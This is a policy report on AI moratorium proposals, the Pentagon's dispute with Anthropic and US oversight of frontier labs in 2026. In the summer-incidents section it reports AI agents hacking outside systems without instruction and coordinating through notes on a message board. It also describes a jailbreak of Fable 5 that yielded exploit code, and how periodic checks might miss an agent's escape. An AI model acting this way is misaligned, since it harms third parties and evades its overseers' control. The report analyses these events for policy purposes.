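Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, propose an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of AI training runs and restricted dangerous research. People could keep using current AI that is safe. The halt would last until development could proceed without risks such as human extinction or war between states. Verification would be central to the agreement because the members wouldn't trust each other.

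States could limit the size of training runs, but that wouldn't be enough for long. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, after three years a lab could get the same result with one twenty-seventh of the computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it applied to quite small data centres, or slow the research that makes software more efficient. That research is much harder to watch than a data centre, since a few people with a modest number of chips can test a new idea.

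A moratorium also needs a response to countries that break the rules or refuse to join. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think such threats may be unnecessary, because leaders who understood the danger would have no reason to build superintelligence unless they believed a rival was doing so. But a government that thinks the danger is small might sign to slow the others down and then cheat.

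Amodei objects that stopping would delay medical and scientific benefits, and he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. The second objection is stronger against a ban that only democracies obey than against the MIRI proposal, which China would have to help lead.

Some American politicians support a ban. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA.

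### Why neither government has agreed to slow down

The American government's main objection is that China might overtake it. In June, Bessent called this the country's biggest risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he added that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that the best protection was for American labs to stay at the frontier. This is a reason to give defenders the best models early, but it doesn't show that labs need to automate their research as fast as possible.

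Trump's objections are also about money and sovereignty. He told the UN in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and before meeting Xi that week he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". After Shenzhen he sounded more open to rules. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him as saying both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also said "whoever wins SI wins". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also reports Trump saying both leaders wanted regulations.

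China's position is less clear. Trump claimed in September that Beijing also wanted to leave AI as it was. Hours later, Xi said AI should always stay under human control, which doesn't commit China to any particular speed. Beijing's most concrete complaint is about access to technology, and Roytburg reports that looser American chip controls were among Xi's main requests. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology.

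Amodei's plan would slow frontier AI development while keeping the best chips from China, so Beijing could reasonably see it as a request to accept second place. But if the United States relaxed its chip controls in exchange for an agreement, it would lose some of the lead that lets it slow down safely. The two governments might trade chips for inspections, but China would then be better placed to race if the agreement collapsed.

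### Preparing to pace without yet doing so

In the Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that governments can prepare for pacing before they decide whether to do it. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, partly because governments might regulate badly. They argue for preparing anyway because leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to take over their companies' research completely by 2028, and the tools for a targeted agreement don't exist. If a serious accident happened before those tools existed, frightened politicians might choose something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

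Fist and colleagues propose five tests for any measure taken now:

1. It should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It should cost little, or be useful in other ways, even if the feared risks never appear.
4. It should not put cautious labs and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It should not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

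Research on verification passes these tests fairly easily. The Institute for Progress wants government and industry to build a data centre where outsiders can check every kind of work, and to hold a contest where teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without being caught. The closest precedent is Project Vela, in which an American defence research agency developed ways to check whether the Soviet Union was obeying the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. The Institute for Progress also recommends using the dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines for very rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures.

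The evidence for preparing has become stronger since August, when the Institute for Progress noted that Anthropic's own results showed a recent speed-up in AI progress but independent benchmarks did not. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. That estimate also makes it less certain that the tools for checking an agreement will be ready in time. If governments need three years to develop them and labs automate their research in two, governments will have to choose between an agreement they can't properly check and no agreement.

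## Can a government compel a private lab to serve its military?

A government that wants to win a race to superintelligence, or to slow one down, needs the cooperation of the companies that build the models. In early 2026 the US Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, demanded to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government threatened to compel the company but blacklisted it instead, and the two sides were still in court in late November.

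### From a contract clause to a blacklist

Until the dispute, the Pentagon and Anthropic had worked together well. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited the two disputed uses.

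In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude's use before a new deployment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general rule on 9 January 2026, when his AI strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous lethal weapons and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably without people. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

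On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused two days later.

On 27 February, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

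### What the Defense Production Act could force a lab to do

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War, and must periodically renew the act's main powers. The act lets a president make companies accept orders for national defence and fill them before anyone else's. The DX rating that the US-China commission wanted for an AGI project is one of the priority ratings used for these orders. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the government can also ask a court to order it to comply.

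Other parts of the act let the government finance new production and demand information from companies. In 2023 Biden used the latter power in an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

How much the act could do to Anthropic depends on what the government asked for:

- **Priority.** The Pentagon could probably make Anthropic serve it before other customers if computing power ran short. This is closest to what the act does for steel or ammunition.
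- **Different contract terms.** The Pentagon could demand the existing Claude Gov without the two restrictions. Federal rules forbid a supplier to give priority orders worse terms than comparable orders, but Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its commercial ones. The rules also let a supplier reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is such a term. The government could reply that the exception is about matters like price and payment, and doesn't let a supplier decide what an army may do.
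- **A different model.** If Claude's training made it refuse certain tasks, new contract terms wouldn't be enough, and Anthropic would have to train it differently. The rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a retrained Claude might count as a new product. But Anthropic already makes a special version for the government, so the Pentagon could call another one a routine variation.

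An order to retrain a model would also raise a free-speech question. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued, among other things, that the government can't compel a company to write code it disagrees with. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

A court might also doubt that a law about production gives the president so much power over AI. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, note that the Supreme Court had ruled a month earlier that a law letting presidents "regulate" imports did not let them impose tariffs. They cite the ruling against the supply-chain designation, but Anthropic could also have cited it against a sweeping order under the Defense Production Act.

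Even a valid order might not produce a useful model. A judge can easily check whether a factory delivered a thousand shells, but not whether a lab did its best to train a reliable autonomous weapon. The engineers could also resign, and if Amodei was right that the technology wasn't ready, the lab couldn't build such a weapon even if it tried.

### What a supply-chain designation does

A supply-chain designation keeps a company's products out of government systems and lets officials make contractors exclude them too, but it doesn't force the company to supply anything. Hegseth used two laws. The first, Section 3252 of the military code, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military computer systems through a globalized technology industry. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives similar powers to federal agencies more widely.

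Endrias and Rozenshtein knew of only one earlier public use of either law. In 2025, intelligence officials excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, from intelligence contracts. No American company was known to have received such a designation.

Section 3252 applies to sensitive systems, such as those that control forces or form part of a weapon. It doesn't let a defence secretary bar a company from other agencies or tell contractors what to buy for unrelated work. Hegseth's announcement of 27 February went much further. Amazon and Google, both military contractors, rent Anthropic the computers it runs on. If neither could do business with Anthropic, the company would lose the computing power it needs to operate. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that Congress had to pass a law to impose comparable restrictions on Huawei.

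### The government's case

The government argues that elected leaders and their commanders decide how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Thayer (2026) defends this view for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objects when a supplier that the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

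Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. There might be no time for a call during an attack. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon feared people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

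The government also argued that it couldn't settle these doubts by inspecting the model. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that the government's lawyers called AI models too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware, so it has to trust whoever trained them. Michael wrote in March that Anthropic had lost that trust by insisting on limits stricter than the law, seeking a role in approving operations and becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press during talks.

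### The company's case

Anthropic replied that it had never tried to run the military. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that his company had never objected to a particular operation. In his view, Anthropic was only declining to sell its product for two uses it wasn't safe for. The company said the two limits had not affected any government mission. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could buy from someone else.

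Anthropic also disputed the technical risk. It can't see what the military asks Claude, and it can't alter or switch off a model once the military has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it found out. Before the ban, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about.

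Anthropic's main legal claim was that the government had punished it for its opinions. Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's four-page memo, which contains the government's whole justification, is dated three days after they announced the ban. It lists the company's dealings with the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The government didn't give the company a chance to respond first.

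The government's own behaviour also cast doubt on the danger. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security in the same week he declared it a risk. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The worry that Claude might refuse to act in battle is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop using it in weapons. Anthropic's lack of a remote switch reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic decides how to train Claude, which affects what it will refuse to do. But the worry doesn't justify barring a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll.

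### Why two courts reached different results

Challenges under FASCSA go to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in San Francisco. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that blocked the Section 3252 designation and Trump's order to the agencies while the case continued.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm but gave more weight to the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. They promised a quick decision on the case itself.

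Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. By then the government had largely given up its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude, and had conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) sets out her three grounds, each sufficient alone: the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, denied it a hearing and exceeded its powers under Section 3252. Lin made the injunction permanent, though she accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

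On 3 September Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Lin's judgment had left the FASCSA designation in place, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

The table compares the two rulings.

| | Lin on Section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority on FASCSA |
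|---|---|---|
| Who has to pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do to a system or product? | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Must they mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Did it matter that Anthropic can't reach a model in use? | Yes, because this undid the government's main reason | No, because Anthropic trains the model beforehand |
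| Did it matter that Anthropic got no warning? | Yes, because it could have corrected a misunderstanding | No, because its reply would not have changed the decision |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To make an example of a critic | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the majority held that whether FASCSA applies depends on what a company does, regardless of its reasons.

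The wording doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the two cases had the same facts and record. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the designation, while the majority found no connection. Both readings have some support, because Anthropic refused the clause and publicly defended its refusal during the same weeks. Still, Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics in the posts that announced the ban, and Michael listed its press contacts as a risk, so it is hard to see how its speech played no part.

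The majority also interpreted manipulation very broadly. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling a product. Every software company arranges its own product. On this reading, a drone maker whose software blocks flights near airports could be a supply-chain risk if the Pentagon wanted to fly there. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented because she thought FASCSA also requires malicious intent.

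Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three is a small number of cases to base a prediction on. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

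In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and order contractors not to use it in their work for the department. According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Other agencies can use Claude. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, although the dispute described in the San Francisco court record is over only two uses.

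### What OpenAI agreed to

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI made a deal to put its models on classified systems, but said it had three limits of its own: no mass surveillance of Americans, no autonomous weapons and no automated high-stakes decisions. It said its contract had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

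If that is true, the Pentagon punished one company for limits it accepted from another. But Endrias and Rozenshtein think the contract language OpenAI published may amount to little more than "all lawful use", because it ties the limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, and the government can change both.

Suppose Pentagon policy requires a person to approve every strike by a certain drone, and a later defence secretary drops the requirement. Under a contract that follows Pentagon policy, the military could then use the model to choose and hit targets without human approval. Under Anthropic's terms, it would still need the company's consent. The two companies may therefore differ mainly in who can change the limits, rather than in what the limits were in February.

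Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was not a neutral judge, since he was writing about his main competitor on the day he lost the government's business. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists a brief supporting Anthropic that some OpenAI and Google employees filed in their personal capacities.

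### How much leverage the state has

Nine months after the Pentagon's ultimatum, Anthropic still had both restrictions in place and the military had no unrestricted version of Claude. Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because most of its money came from outside the military. It told the courts that the dispute could cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. A start-up that sold mainly to the military would have found it much harder to refuse.

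Hegseth's most powerful measure was the ban on other companies' dealings with Anthropic, because it threatened the company's supply of computing power. Lin blocked the ban within four weeks. The episode suggests that the state can threaten a lab's survival without owning any of it, but that an American court may stop the threat quickly. A lab with less money for lawyers, or one whose cloud providers cut it off before a judge could act, might have given in.

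The September ruling gives the government more leverage over other labs. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) warns that officials could use FASCSA against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. A lab that wants defence customers may now accept "any lawful use" terms without contesting them.

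The government's leverage also depends on how easily it can do without a lab. American forces reportedly used Claude in strikes on Iran hours after Trump's ban. The National Security Agency began using Claude Mythos in April, according to news reports that Lin cites. The government could still exclude Anthropic because OpenAI and others had models that were nearly as good. If one lab pulled far ahead during an intelligence explosion, excluding it would hurt the government more than the lab. The government would then have to bargain with the lab, compel it to cooperate or take it over.

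No court has settled whether the government can compel a private lab to serve its military. Because Hegseth dropped his threat, judges never had to decide whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to override a lab's usage limits or make it train a different model, or whether such an order would violate the lab's freedom of speech. The D.C. Circuit may reconsider whether FASCSA covers a company that means no harm. It is also unclear when the government may punish a company that refuses a contract term and publicly explains why.

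The rulings also did not depend on whether the two disputed uses are legal. A clause that allows "any lawful use" permits whatever the law does not forbid, and Amodei objected that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

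## How does the US government oversee frontier labs?

The United States has no general licensing system for AI models. Apart from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government has influenced frontier labs mostly by asking for their cooperation. Between June and December 2026 it invited them to submit new models for review, discussed taking shares in them, signed a safety accord with six companies and created a task force. But it also once issued a legally binding order for Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models.

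### An invitation to test models before release

The White House planned a signing ceremony on 21 May for an order on frontier models. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed the event over concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive. The draft would have given officials 90 days with each model before release, but the version President Trump signed on 2 June gives them 30.

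*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House order, is mainly about hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks, develops classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered and can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other partner. The developer and officials then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

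All of this is voluntary for the labs, and the order states that it does not authorize a mandatory licensing system. Its deadlines apply only to government agencies. Still, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order creates lasting procedures for testing models before release. A later president or Congress could use the same tests in a compulsory system.

Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also supported it but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had "hastily dismantled" in its first year.

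Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August and discussed it with the largest companies at the White House three days later, but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the June order classifies only the tests and the threshold for covered models, so observers had expected the rest of the framework to be published.

Some details still came out. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) compiles them from people familiar with the talks and from other news reports. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one of these people said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a version that is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment,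 and even the developer's employees may have only limited access to it.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. The US government worries most about Chinese open-weight models, but a voluntary American review could do little about them. The omission matters more for American companies that publish their weights. They don't know whether they can submit a model for review, and they fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

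The review also has a large gap, because the NSA's tests measure hacking but not the ability to automate AI research. A model that could start an intelligence explosion would probably be good at hacking too, since both depend on skill with code, but the tests weren't designed to warn officials of that risk.

The order's clearest effect came before the framework was ready. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in late June the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and that OpenAI agreed. OpenAI had just seen the government restrict Anthropic's models after officials became worried about them.

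### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organizations could use it to defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

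Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same weaknesses, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

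Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had assessed the risk itself. He also said that this kind of letter doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

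Both grounds are doubtful. The regulation covers particular countries, but the letter required a licence for any foreign national to use Fable 5. Both grounds also assume that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, but Commerce had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it didn't yet have that power.

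The government could argue that giving foreign labs access to a model amounts to transferring it, because they can distil any model they can use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under existing rules, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can count as an export, but giving them the machine-readable version does not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chat with Fable 5 an export.

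Anthropic objected to the letter but obeyed it and negotiated, while one of its customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued. On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the June order had ruled out a formal approval system four weeks earlier.

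Anthropic made several concessions. It added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Lutnick's letter listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for government testing.

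Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. A lab can legally decline a review, but it now has reason to fear a letter like Anthropic's if it does.

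### Talks about a government shareholding

The administration also considered owning part of the labs. In June, officials were discussing whether OpenAI and others might voluntarily give the government some of their shares. Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* traces the idea to OpenAI's Sam Altman, who first proposed it in 2025.

By early July the talks centred on a suggestion by OpenAI executives that each leading American AI company put 5 per cent of its shares into a public fund, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Ziady (2026) in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. The fund would resemble Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends. OpenAI's share would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. The newspaper's sources said the talks were at an early stage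 and a deal might need an act of Congress. It was unclear whether other companies supported the plan. Thubron, in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, reports that Anthropic was not taking part.

A 5 per cent holding would give the government little formal control over a lab. The government received no board seats when it took nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. A stake might influence the government more than the lab, because officials deciding whether to suspend a model would know that the suspension could reduce the value of the public's shares. Critics of the plan have pointed out this conflict of interest.

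### How the summer's incidents changed the debate

The June order and the suspension dealt with people who might use AI for hacking. Over the summer, labs disclosed that their own AI agents had broken into outside systems without being told to. OpenAI traced its July breach of Hugging Face back to early May, when agents struggling with security tests began leaving notes for one another. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared partial hacks and divided up the work. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems during tests, and Meta reported one involving its own model. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. These disclosures gave the government a new problem, because a review before release can't prevent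 an accident during testing. The White House talks on 4 August followed several of the disclosures, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). In the September White House accord, companies promised to keep their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. By October, officials were considering whether to require reports of such incidents.

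### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter other systems unexpectedly.
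2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer reaches further than the June order because it starts during training instead of shortly before release. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord creates no legal duty, penalty or government certification, and that no federal agency supervises compliance. The accord also doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards themselves.

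The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. For example, if a lab checks once a week whether its test agents can reach the internet, an auditor could truthfully report that the lab carries out every check, even though an agent could escape and do damage between two of them.

The accord probably changes some companies more than others. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that many developers already had internal safety teams, so the outside auditors and board committees may be the larger change. Anthropic had promised earlier that month to give outside evaluators ongoing access. The meetings on standards also carry some legal risk, since plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

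### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. They have 120 days to report on AI's opportunities and risks, so the report is due around 1 February 2027.

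Clayton called the government "the cop on the beat" in an interview on 17 October, MeriTalk reported. He said companies are responsible if their products hack a website, even when an AI agent acted without instructions. He gave the example of Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. The government told the company to help the affected organizations repair their systems and prevent a repeat. Clayton said the force was considering mandatory incident reports, which would go beyond anything in the accord.

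The force met the accord's signatories on 3 December and set dates for the first steps. According to the White House statement that Reuters summarized, the companies made these promises:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce a process for introducing its internal controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review whether the company is complying with the accord.

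The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the companies have to finish the standards the auditors will check. This could help if the auditors contribute to better standards, but it could also leave them with little to measure at first. The wording about the board committees is weaker than the rest because the January date is only an aim.

The dates still make the accord easier to enforce politically. By early February, outsiders can ask whether each company has hired an auditor and whether its board committee has met. Clayton's force can use the answers in its report, which is due a day or so after the last deadline.

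### Is self-policing too weak?

Voluntary safety pledges have a mixed record. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep the pledges they had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. Only some clearly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). By then, companies had made some progress on testing and cybersecurity, but less on publishing what their models could do. It was unclear whether the pledges had led to any of this progress.

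The commercial pressure to break such a promise is much stronger in a race. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault a week before a launch worth a billion dollars. Releasing the model anyway could bring a fine or a court order if a law prohibited it, but under the accord the company risks only embarrassment, and only if someone makes the finding public.

Critics also object to secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, said of the August framework: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Representative Lori Trahan argued that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency", where people can question it. Her objection applies even more to the Super Intelligence Force, because the head of the intelligence agencies runs it. Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would create a federal framework under civilian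 leadership, with independent evaluations of models. Congress was still considering the bill in October.

Some opponents of heavy regulation also dislike the present arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's approach. After the suspension, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer, partly because with a published rule it would have known in advance what Commerce would accept.

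### Can a government racing China afford more?

Supporters of a light approach reply that strict oversight would help China. The administration had this worry when it postponed the June order. During the suspension, technology investors warned that taking American models offline gave Chinese open-source competitors a chance to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. Clayton has said he wants the government to stay informed without holding companies back.

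Some kinds of oversight would slow American labs more than others. The Institute for Progress estimates that the US leads China by about eight months. If all work stopped during the review of each model, a 90-day review would use up about three-eighths of that lead and a 30-day review about an eighth. But a lab can train its next model while officials test the current one. Delaying a release also gives Chinese labs less time to distil the model, although the American lab would lose a month of sales under a 30-day review.

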